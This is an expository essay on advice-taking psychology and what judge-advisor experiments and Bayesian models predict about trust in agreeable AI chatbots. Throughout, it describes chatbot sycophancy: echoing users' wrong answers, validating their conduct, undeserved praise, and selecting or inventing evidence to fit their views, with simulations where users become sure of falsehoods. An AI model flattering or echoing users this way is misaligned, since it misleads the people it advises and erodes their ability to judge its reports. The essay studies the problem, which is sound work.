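# What advice-taking psychology predicts about trust in agreeable AI advisors

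## How advice-taking is measured and how much people discount advice

Advice-taking psychology uses experiments to study how people use someone else's opinion when making their own judgments. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked how far people move toward advice, which advisors influence them most, and whether they end up more accurate. The advice in these experiments mostly came from other people or consisted of numbers that the experimenters falsely attributed to other people. A few of the advisors were algorithms. The findings have a new use now that people ask AI chatbots questions, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking.

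Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its users regardless of merit. They have documented it in chatbots from several developers, and it takes three forms. A system may change its opinion to match the user's. For example, it may confirm a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or answer "Canberra" and then switch to "Sydney" when the user complains. It may also validate the user's conduct, such as by telling a user who stormed out on a sister that leaving was the healthy choice. Finally, it may give undeserved praise, such as calling a mediocre business plan brilliant. A chatbot that agrees with a user who happens to be right may be doing its job, so a single agreeable reply doesn't prove sycophancy. The reply is sycophantic if it would have been just as agreeable had the user been wrong.

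### The judge-advisor system

Most of the evidence on advice comes from one experimental set-up, the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, answers a question, usually with a number, such as the distance between two cities or the calories in a boiled egg. The judge then sees an advisor's answer to the same question and gives a final answer. Experimenters often pay for accuracy, so the judge has a reason to use the advice well. In the cleanest versions, the advice is independent, meaning the advisor formed it without reference to the judge's own answer.

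The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) asked students what year the Suez Canal opened. In the paper's sample question, the judge first estimates 1905 and the advisor says 1830. If the judge then settles on 1885, the estimate has moved 20 years out of a possible 75, and the weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so this judge's error falls from 36 years to 16. Averaging the two estimates would have given 1867.5, an error of 1.5 years.

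If the advisor also says 1905, the bottom of the fraction is 1905 − 1905 = 0, and the weight is undefined whatever the judge does next. The advice may still have mattered a great deal, since the judge may now feel sure of 1905 and stop thinking about it, but the formula can't capture that effect. The measure is hardly better when the advice is very close to the judge's first answer. If the advisor says 1904, a judge who stays at 1905 scores 0 and a judge who shifts by a single year scores 1. The standard measure therefore can't register the influence of an advisor who simply agrees, which is the concern with sycophantic AI. An experimenter can count how often the advisor's answer matches the judge's first answer, but this agreement rate describes the advisor's behavior, not its effect on the judge.

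*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports an experiment in which 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals and then received advice. They were told the advice came from a person who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier experiment, but a computer generated it by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5 to 75 percent. When the advice was closest to their estimate, students kept their first answer about 80 percent of the time, which the usual measure scores as ignoring the advisor. Yet the closest advice also raised their confidence most, as rated before and after on a seven-point scale. The gain shrank as the advice got further from their estimate and disappeared at a distance of 35 to 40 percent. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calorie content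 of foods, found the same pattern. The smallest gap was 5 percent, so exact agreement remained untested, but the results give no sign that confidence would drop there.

### How far people move

To call a weight too low, one has to know what it should have been. Suppose that judge and advisor are both free of systematic bias and that their errors are independent, with variances σ²(judge) and σ²(advisor). The weight that minimises the expected squared error of the final answer is

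best weight = σ²(judge) / (σ²(judge) + σ²(advisor))

Two equally good estimators should therefore each get a weight of 0.5, and their average has half the error variance of either one alone. If the advisor's variance is half the judge's, the best weight for the advice rises to 0.67. Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, relative to one's own opinion. A weight of 0.4 discounts a peer's advice mildly but an expert's seriously. Jaquiery, in the thesis chapter *Context of advice*, points out that many experiments never establish the right weight and report only whether weights went up or down. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and also list better benchmarks among the things the field still needs.

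Even so, the early experiments clearly showed that people discount advice. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task, then stopped telling them the correct answers and offered advice instead. By Yaniv's account of the results, participants moved only about 20 to 30 percent of the way toward the advice. They also seemed to take advice for two reasons that don't depend on its quality. Even well-trained participants took a little advice from novices, apparently because people dislike refusing help outright, and they took about twice as much on the most important judgments, apparently to share the responsibility.

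*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies that measured how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth that asked what they would pay for it. Participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. The studies also found that an advisor's reputation forms quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

Yaniv measured the shortfall by having thirty students date fifteen historical events, then showing them estimates from other students who were about as accurate. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have been 0.44. The shortfall reduced accuracy surprisingly little, though, because most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Advice cut the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and adding the missing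 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another 3 to 6 percent.

Advice has to be a real second opinion to improve accuracy, however. In another of Yaniv's studies, a computer made up the advice by moving each participant's own answer 15 to 75 years earlier or later. None of the 76 participants realized this. They gave the advice average weights between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on how far it was from their own answer and how much they knew, which is about what they would have given a fellow student's advice. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4. This is some evidence, from well before chatbots, that people do not easily notice when advice is derived from what they have just said.

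A meta-analysis has since pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 samples and 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39, which is above the early figures but below 0.5, and signs of publication bias suggest that the true average is somewhat lower. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture made no detectable difference, but descriptions of the advisor did. Judges moved 32 percent of the way toward advisors described as low in quality, 37 percent toward advisors about whose quality they were told nothing informative, and 48 percent toward advisors described as high in quality. The meta-analysts treat the first two figures as equal because they are so close, although the difference was statistically significant in a model that adjusted for other features of the studies. A good label therefore helps an advisor more than a bad label hurts, and judges without first-hand evidence of an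 advisor's quality depend on the label.

In the pooled data, judges who had no telling information about the advisor moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 percent on uncertain or subjective ones. This difference may not carry over to sycophantic validation or praise from an AI, which also concerns subjective questions, such as whether someone behaved well or wrote a good poem. The subjective questions in these experiments were things like stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, which are very different from a family quarrel, and at least one earlier experiment found that people took less advice on matters of personal taste than on hard factual questions.

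### What the averages hide

Some people do shift a bit more than a third of the way toward advice, but an average weight of 0.39 can arise without them. If 55 judges out of 100 keep their first answer, 25 switch to the advice and 20 split the difference, the mean weight is 0.35, although no judge moved 35 percent of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts Soll and Larrick's 2009 objection that a reported mean looks like weighted averaging when people may be using a mixture of strategies. Yaniv's first study already showed signs of such a mixture. Of 450 single trials, 58 percent had weights of 0.3 or below, 22 percent had weights of 0.7 or above, and only 20 percent fell in the middle, where a judge who valued both opinions about equally would land.

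Himmelstein (2022) built this into a two-stage statistical model called a "dual hurdle". The judge first quickly chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to decide how far to move, which takes more effort. When Himmelstein reanalysed older data sets, including the one on distances between capitals, the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between.

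*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. So the strong version of the objection, that people either ignore advice or adopt it fully, is overstated. But the studies differed widely, as did the people within them, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

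Two advisors can earn different average weights because judges dismiss one of them more often, or because judges consider both but move further toward one. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* reports that Chinese participants took more advice than German ones because they more often averaged their own opinion with the advice. The meta-analysis found no effect of individualism across many countries, however, so the cultural difference may not be reliable. An experiment that reported only the mean weights for a flattering chatbot and a blunt one would not show whether people dismissed one more often or moved further toward the other when they considered both.

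### Why people discount advice

The best-known explanation for why people discount advice, from Yaniv, is that they know the reasons behind their own answer but cannot see the advisor's, so their own answer looks better supported. This fits the finding that students who knew more history gave advice a weight of 0.20 while those who knew less gave it 0.33, since more knowledge means more reasons to call to mind. Yaniv also argued against the idea that people stick with a first answer out of commitment to it, noting that the judges typed their answers in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify themselves to anyone.

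In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche and colleagues (2018) showed judges their own estimates labelled as an advisor's, and an advisor's estimates labelled as their own. As Jaquiery describes the result, judges favoured whichever estimate they believed was theirs. Yaniv's account has difficulty explaining this, because switching the labels does not switch the reasons behind the estimates. A defender could reply that people find reasons on the spot for any number they think is theirs, but this gives up most of the original idea, because the belief about ownership would then come before the reasons.

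In an earlier label swap, Harvey and Harries (2004) found evidence against anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. If anchoring were responsible, judges should have stayed near the number they had actually started from, but they stayed near the one labelled as theirs. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* still lists anchoring and hidden reasons as mechanisms that could operate together. Both may contribute, but neither looks like the main cause given the results of the label swaps.

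Overconfidence is a more obvious explanation. People think they are better than they are, so they give their own opinions too much weight. There is good evidence that confidence plays a part, since judges discount advice less when a blurry photograph makes the task hard, and more when an experimenter has made them feel powerful. But Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people give the advisor too little weight even by their own ratings of how good they are compared with the advisor, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. The same study compared revising one's own estimate with combining the estimates of other people. Participants often ignored advice in the first case and averaged in the second, although they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. People evidently know how to combine opinions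 but do it badly when one of the opinions is their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) likewise trace the bias to holding a prior opinion of one's own.

The most demanding recent test also found that people give their own judgment too much weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was drifting and state their confidence. Each participant worked with seven artificial advisers. Some were more or less accurate than the participant, some were more or less confident, and one matched the participant on both. Participants learned about each adviser over 54 trials with full feedback, and the researchers used a Bayesian model to calculate the best use participants could have made of what they knew on each trial. Participants adapted to the different advisers but were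 still much less accurate than they could have been, and most of this shortfall occurred with the best advisers. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how good they and the advisers were. Participants still gave their own judgment too much weight, and they still failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to the particular answer they were considering.

Other explanations for discounting have fared worse. Naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are and that people who disagree must be biased, would explain why judges resist advice but not why they adjust their answers at all. It also fails to explain why, in experiments where pairs had to agree on an answer, people afterwards stayed close to the joint answer instead of returning to their own. Another explanation is that people cling to a first answer because of the effort they put into it.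 If so, harder work should produce more discounting. Jaquiery found no direct test of this, but difficult tasks generally produce less.

Trouche and colleagues asked what discounting might be for. Advisors sometimes have interests of their own, and a person who discounts all advice a little is harder to exploit. Jaquiery adds that even an honest advisor may have thought less hard about the problem than the person who has it, or may explain the advice badly, so a general preference for one's own opinion could be sensible in ordinary life even if it loses money in a laboratory. Judges do give less weight to advisors with a visible conflict of interest, which is consistent with guarding against exploitation. But people also discounted the artificial advisors in the dot experiment, which had no interests to guard against. People may discount advice by default, even in a laboratory, but this explanation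 is difficult to test if the default always applies.

All these accounts explain why people resist opinions that differ from their own, but an agreeable advisor doesn't offer a differing opinion. If the bias comes down to favouring whatever is "mine", as the label swaps suggest, then users may extend the favour they normally keep for their own opinions to an AI system that repeats their views. No experiment described so far tests this directly, and the fact that people discount advice doesn't show that they are protected against flattery.

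### Trust and influence

Stated trust is what people report when asked about an advisor, such as whether it is competent, whether it is honest and whether they would consult it again. Their answers can mix performance trust, the belief that the advisor is capable and reliable, with moral trust, the belief that it is honest and means well. Influence is the change that advice makes in a person's answer, confidence or intended action. Researchers have often treated influence as a sign of trust, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the weight of advice as an index of "trust behaviour". Trust and influence often go together, but there are enough exceptions to make it risky to infer one from the other.

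Advice can influence people who don't trust it. In a 2017 experiment that Jaquiery reviews, experimenters gave judges numbers and told them that the numbers came from a random number generator. The judges should have given these numbers no weight, but they gave them roughly as much as they gave advice from people who were not described as experts. Presumably few of the judges would have said that they trusted a random number generator.

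People can also correctly judge which source is better and fail to act on it. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) asked people directly about groups of advisors, and they rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that when judges use advice, they give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

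The gap between measured and actual influence is likely to be wider with an agreeable advisor, because the user has no reason to change their answer. The students who kept their own distance estimates after nearly identical advice showed no influence by the standard formula, but the advice clearly affected their confidence. Anyone studying the first form of sycophancy, in which the advisor changes its opinion to match the user's, therefore has to record confidence alongside the answer, or set up a case where the user is wrong and check whether they still hold the wrong answer after the conversation. Validation and praise usually produce no number to track, so experimenters have to ask about conduct, such as whether the user who walked out on a sister now intends to apologise, or whether the user with the mediocre business plan borrows the money.

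## What an advisor's agreement is worth as evidence

When an advisor agrees with a judge's answer, the judge has no reason to change it but may have good reason to be more confident in it. How much more confident depends on what the advisor would have said if the judge had been wrong. An advisor who worked out the question independently might have caught the mistake, but one who repeats whatever it hears would have agreed anyway.

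### Agreement on a two-option question

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether a lease allows the tenant to sublet. The judge picks the right answer with probability a. The advisor repeats the judge's answer with probability s. Otherwise it answers independently and is right with probability b.

If the judge is right, the advisor can agree by echoing or by finding the right answer itself, so it agrees with probability s + (1 − s)b. If the judge is wrong, the advisor can agree by echoing or by making the same mistake, so it agrees with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − b). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier agreement is when the judge is right than when the judge is wrong:

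likelihood ratio of agreement = [s + (1 − s)b] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Under Bayes' rule, the advisor's agreement multiplies the odds that the judge is right by this ratio. Suppose the judge is right 70 percent of the time and the advisor, when independent, 80 percent. The judge starts with odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the advisor never echoes, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, the odds rise to 9.33, and the judge should be about 90 percent sure. If the advisor echoes half the time (s = 0.5), the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the judge should be 78 percent sure. At s = 0.9 the ratio is 0.98 / 0.92, or about 1.07. At s = 1 the ratio is 1, so the advisor's agreement doesn't change the odds.

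| Chance of echoing (s) | How often the advisor agrees | Judge's confidence after agreement | Judge's confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 71% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | never happens |

Disagreement is equally strong evidence however often the advisor echoes the judge. An echo always agrees, so an advisor who disagrees must have answered independently. The probability of disagreement is (1 − s)(1 − b) if the judge is right and (1 − s)b if the judge is wrong. The factor (1 − s) cancels, leaving a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the judge should be only 37 percent sure of the first answer. The judge should take an objection from a habitual flatterer as seriously as one from a blunt advisor with the same skill.

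The flatterer rarely objects, even when the judge is wrong. Out of 100 questions, this judge gets 30 wrong. An independent advisor would object to 24 of those 30 answers, an advisor who echoes half the time to 12, and one who echoes nine times in ten to two or three. A judge who always switches after an objection would end up with 80 right answers with the independent advisor, 75 with the one who echoes half the time, and 71 with the one who echoes nine times in ten.

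These figures assume that the advisor echoes the judge just as readily when the judge is wrong as when the judge is right. *When experts disagree* (2006), a paper in the philosophy of testimony, disputes the general principle that agreement from a source that isn't independent adds nothing, and a change to the numbers shows one way the principle can fail. Suppose a chatbot echoes 90 percent of correct answers but only 50 percent of wrong ones, because some mistakes are too blatant to endorse. Its agreement should then leave the judge 79 percent sure instead of 71, and its disagreement should leave the judge only about 10 percent sure. A high rate of echoing therefore doesn't make agreement worthless unless the advisor would have agreed just as often with a wrong answer.

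Echoing weakens agreement as evidence more when there are more than two options. A judge and an independent advisor who are both wrong may then pick different wrong answers, so they are less likely to agree by chance and their agreement is stronger evidence. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, agreement from an independent advisor should make the judge 97 percent sure, but agreement from one who echoes half the time should still leave the judge only 80 percent sure.

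### Detecting an echo from the agreement rate

A judge can sometimes catch an echoing advisor without ever learning the correct answers. An independent advisor agrees when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a judge does better than chance, an independent advisor's rate of agreement with the judge increases with the advisor's skill. An advisor who is always right agrees exactly when the judge is right, so no independent advisor can agree with the judge more often than the judge is right. If the judge is right 70 percent of the time and the advisor agrees 81 percent of the time, some of the agreement must come from the advisor echoing the judge.

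The size of the excess also gives a lower limit on the echoing. If r is the agreement rate, s must be at least (r − a) / (1 − a), which here is 0.11 / 0.30, or 37 percent. The true figure in the example is higher, at 50 percent, because the advisor also makes its own mistakes.

The rule misses mild echoing. With these numbers, an advisor could echo the judge about a fifth of the time without pushing the agreement rate above 70 percent. The rule also needs a run of questions, though not a very long one, since even a perfect independent advisor would agree with this judge ten times in a row less than 3 percent of the time. A high rate can also arise without any flattery, because judge and advisor share the same misconceptions. Their agreement is still worth less than it would be if the advisor's errors were unrelated to the judge's.

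The biggest difficulty is that the judge has to know how often they are right. Suppose the judge in the example believes the figure is 90 percent when it is really 70. An agreement rate of 81 percent now looks possible for an independent advisor. Assuming independence, the judge would calculate that the advisor is right 89 percent of the time and that an answer they agree on is nearly 99 percent likely to be correct, when the true figure is 78 percent. The same judge would underrate an honest advisor. An independent advisor who is right 80 percent of the time would agree on only 62 percent of the questions, and the judge would infer an accuracy of 65 percent. An overconfident judge therefore fails to notice the flatterer and rates it well above the better advisor.

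According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), a 2025 paper by Gentzkow and colleagues proves a similar result in a more general setting: people who judge a source's accuracy by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to trust like-minded sources too much, even if that reasoning is only slightly biased.

### How agreement affects people's confidence

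People become more confident when others agree with them, even when they know the agreement means little. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked participants to estimate the calories in portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt, and to rate their confidence. Participants then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. On half the trials, participants read that the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they read that the estimates came from those in the pool closest to their own.

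A participant should learn very little from opinions picked for being close to their own estimate, because in a pool of 100 somebody will nearly always have given a similar number, whether or not it is right. Such opinions show little more than that the estimate is not absurdly far from everyone else's. Yet participants became more confident after seeing the hand-picked opinions and not after seeing the random ones, according to extracts from the study in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*. They also bet on the accuracy of their final estimates on 58 percent of trials after the hand-picked opinions and 42 percent after the random ones, even though their estimates were more accurate after the random ones. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky stress in the abstract of a 2008 conference talk on the same experiments that participants knew on each trial how the opinions had been sampled.

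Yaniv and colleagues conclude that people attend to how well opinions agree but neglect how they came to agree. They call the result "spurious consensus". People also undervalue independent opinions, because these often conflict. In an online discussion of their later paper, *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel add that participants had no reason to suspect the advisors of conspiring. This is a fair point, and it may limit how far the finding extends to chatbots, which some users do suspect of flattery. But the participants didn't need to suspect anyone, because the selection of opinions was already described on the screen.

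A reader of the blog post asked whether the labels or the opinions themselves caused the effect. The opinions did differ. Schultze and colleagues point out that the hand-picked estimates were closer to the judge's own as well as to each other, so closeness to the judge might explain part of the apparent effect of consensus. In their own experiments, students became more confident after a single advisor gave them advice nearly identical to their own estimates, so confidence can rise without a consensus among several people. This makes the result more relevant to a chatbot, which is usually the only advisor in the conversation.

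In those experiments, Schultze and colleagues also tested advice at 15 evenly spaced distances from the judge's own answer. They found that as the distance grows, the weight judges give the advice first rises steeply and then slowly declines. They suggest that judges treat very close advice as practically the same answer and see nothing to adjust. Earlier studies had found only that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own answer, because sorting advice or responses into a few broad categories hid what happens at very small distances. When people see several opinions, they also tend to drop the most distant ones and average the rest.

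The absolute size of the adjustment kept growing, roughly in proportion to the distance, all the way to advice 75 percent above or below the student's estimate. Social judgment theory, which comes from older research on attitude change, had predicted that very distant advice would move people less in absolute terms than moderately distant advice, but there was no sign of that in this range. If the pattern holds for AI, a chatbot that shades its answers toward the user's view will have less influence on the user's answer and more on their confidence.

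Participants in the two sets of experiments went wrong for different reasons, however. The students who estimated distances falsely believed that a skilled stranger had independently arrived at nearly the same number, and given that belief, it was sensible to feel surer. The participants who estimated calories had a true belief about where the opinions came from but failed to use it. Flattery from an AI could mislead people in either way, and theorists disagree about whether it would mislead someone who reasoned perfectly.

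### The argument that listeners can correct for a slant

A listener who knows how much an advisor shades the truth can correct for it. Suppose a homeowner tells a chatbot that a renovation should cost $100,000. The chatbot's own estimate is $140,000, but it reports $120,000, halfway to what the homeowner expects. A homeowner who knows that the chatbot always goes halfway can double the $20,000 gap between their figure and the reported one to recover the $140,000 estimate. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) builds a model on this idea to explain why, in its experiment, sycophantic AI advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. In the model, users who anticipate sycophancy correct for it, so the amount of it doesn't affect their choices. Sycophancy matters when users are naive about it or when there is more of it than they are used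 to.

The best-known economic theory of flattery also assumes that listeners understand it. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers firms that judge workers subjectively and so give them a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism with a boss who needs to know some number but has only a rough estimate. An employee can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever find out the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then puts effort into finding out what the boss thinks instead of into the problem.

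This theory holds even if everyone is rational. Prendergast shows that a firm that anticipates conformity may choose to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, but the conformity still causes inefficiency. So the theory supports only part of the argument for correction. A boss who understands yes-men needn't believe them, but may still end up less informed than with an honest employee. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that this loss is unavoidable. They argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get workers both to work hard and to report truthfully.

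*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection. The theory gives bosses a strong reason to hide their opinions until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions obvious. The post suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Many chatbot users also give their opinion along with the question, although they have no superior to impress. They could get more independent advice by leaving their opinion out.

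Correction is also harder than the renovation example suggests. A homeowner who thinks the chatbot moves only a quarter of the way will infer a cost of about $127,000, which is still far too low. A yes-or-no question has no gap to double, and an echoed "yes" looks the same as an honest one. A judge who knows s exactly can therefore discount the agreement correctly but can't recover the advisor's real opinion. The judge in the table who is 78 percent sure is making no mistake, but an advisor who didn't echo would have been more informative.

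Even a listener who knows the advisor's policy may not know how reliable the advisor is. Cheng and Reshidi model a company whose AI may be less reliable on a user's topic than its advertised results suggest. The company wants the AI to look as good as advertised. A reliable model gives more weight to its own evidence, so its answers are further from what the user expects. If the user expects 100 and the evidence points to 150, a very reliable model might answer 140, while a weaker one, relying more on what the user already believed, might answer 120. The weaker model can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating. The incentive changes if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose a weak model, so the company benefits from having the model shade some of its answers toward what the user already thinks. This slant persists even though the user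 knows the company's policy and reasons correctly, and agreement brings the company no direct reward, because the user doesn't know whether a given answer came from a model as good as advertised.

### Models in which rational users go astray

A user who doesn't realise that an AI is choosing evidence to fit their views can't correct for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI their hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. The user updates by Bayes' rule but treats the examples as a fair sample of the world. Suppose that many such users each start out 60 percent confident in theory A and 40 percent confident in theory B, and that each voices A or B with those probabilities. Their average belief in A stays at 60 percent however long they talk, because the examples don't depend on which theory is true.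 But each user becomes steadily surer of one theory. In the long run, about 60 users in 100 will be almost certain of A and the other 40 almost certain of B, whichever theory is true.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them new sequences. Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might next see 8-10-12. Such a sequence would rarely come up in random draws from the even numbers, so seeing it in a random draw would be a good reason to favour the narrower rule, but it is no reason to do so if the chatbot picked it to fit the guess.

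The researchers compared five chatbots. When the sequences came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1 percent when the chatbot chose sequences that contradicted their guess and 8.4 percent when it chose sequences that confirmed it. Only 5.9 percent found the rule with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which sequences to choose. Of these four groups, the two that found the rule least often grew more confident between the first and third rounds. Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the ordinary one. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and by 56.8 with the random list.

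The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots in how many people found the rule was small enough to be chance, but the difference between the ordinary chatbot and the random list was too large for that. More people dropped out of the random-list group, where 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, but even counting all of them as failures, about a quarter of the group found the rule. A fifth chatbot was told to validate participants enthusiastically but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8 percent of its users succeeded. So there is no sign that praise did the harm. The ordinary chatbot seems to have misled people through its choice of examples, which is harder to notice than a compliment. Nobody told participants how the chatbot chose its sequences, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had known.

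*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the user knows about the sycophancy, though only in simulation. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, picking each claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers counted how often the user ever became 99 percent sure of the falsehood. For a user who trusts the chatbot, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so reaching that point takes only 12 more reports for the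 falsehood than for the truth.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened to half of the users who took a chatbot to be impartial when it was sycophantic in every reply, and even sycophancy in one reply out of ten detectably increased the rate. Banning invented evidence reduced the problem but did not solve it, because the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention.

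The researchers then simulated users who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but had to infer from the conversation how often this one did so. These users did far better, but when between 10 and 50 percent of the replies were sycophantic, they still became sure of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the sycophancy became so obvious that users stopped believing the chatbot and became sure of the falsehood less often. Informed users had more trouble with a chatbot that only selected true facts than with one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to the result in economics that a prosecutor who controls the evidence can secure more convictions even when the court understands the strategy.

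The paper's title makes the danger to informed users sound greater than it is. Someone who starts at even odds and updates correctly will reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood at most 1 time in 99, because otherwise such confidence wouldn't be justified. This limit applies to the average over the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible, so the risk can be higher at some levels. It is still far below the one-in-two risk for naive users of a fully sycophantic chatbot. As the researchers emphasise, even a small risk could harm many people if enough of them use chatbots. But most of the harm in their simulations came from users' false beliefs about the chatbot.

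The two sides therefore differ mainly in whether they assume users know how the AI chooses what to tell them. In the cases where Conlon and Schwardmann find that sycophancy makes no difference, users know about the slant and allow for it. The users who go badly astray in the other models take slanted evidence for a fair sample. Real users probably fall somewhere between, and knowing about the slant may not be enough for them. The participants who estimated calories knew how the opinions had been picked and still bet more on their answers. Chandra and colleagues also mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect during long delusional conversations that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued.

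A user also can't easily tell from a single conversation how much a chatbot is echoing them. Cheng and Reshidi open their paper with two exchanges about intermittent fasting. In one, the user suggests that the evidence is strong, and the assistant says the user is right. In the other, the user suggests fasting is mostly a fad, and the assistant calls the scepticism justified. Anyone who read both exchanges would see that the agreement was worth very little, but each user normally sees only one.

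## How people judge an advisor they cannot check

A judge can detect an echoing advisor from its agreement rate only if they know how often their own answers are right. Few people know this. They usually know only their own opinion and whether the advisor shares it, and they can't look up the answer. Psychologists have studied what happens to trust in this situation by having volunteers deal with several artificial advisors and giving only some of the volunteers feedback, in the form of the correct answers.

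### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people without feedback judge an advisor by whether the advisor agrees with them and how sure they were of their own answer. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, and will trust that person less next time. Someone who was guessing learns little about the advisor either way. They call this the "agreement-in-confidence" heuristic. It makes sense when the advice is independent, because two people who are usually right will usually agree, but it fails when the person and the advisor make the same mistakes. In an example from their 2019 preprint, a guest at a blind tasting who feels sure that the wine is expensive will take anyone who disagrees for a novice, even if that person is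 a brilliant sommelier.

The researchers wrote down three rules a judge could use to estimate an advisor's accuracy. Under each rule, the advisor earns a score for every answer, and the estimate is the average score.

- **Accuracy:** 1 if the advisor was right, 0 if it was wrong. This rule needs feedback.
- **Consensus:** 1 if the advisor agreed with the judge's first answer, 0 if it disagreed.
- **Confidence-weighted agreement:** p if the advisor agreed and 1 − p if it disagreed, where p is the probability the judge gave to their own first answer being right.

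Suppose a judge answers ten questions, feeling 90 percent sure of five answers and 60 percent sure of the rest. One advisor agrees with all five confident answers and two of the unsure ones. Another agrees with two of the confident answers and all five unsure ones. Both agree with seven of the ten answers, so the consensus rule gives each 0.7. The confidence rule gives the first (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.69 and the second (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.51. If the judge's confidence helps predict who is right, the confidence rule has detected a real difference between the advisors without any feedback.

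It does much worse with an advisor that echoes the judge. Suppose the same judge is right on 90 percent of the confident answers and 60 percent of the unsure ones, or 75 percent overall. In the long run, the three rules would give three different advisors the following scores.

| Advisor | Accuracy rule | Consensus rule | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
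| Independent, always right | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Repeats whatever the judge answers | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

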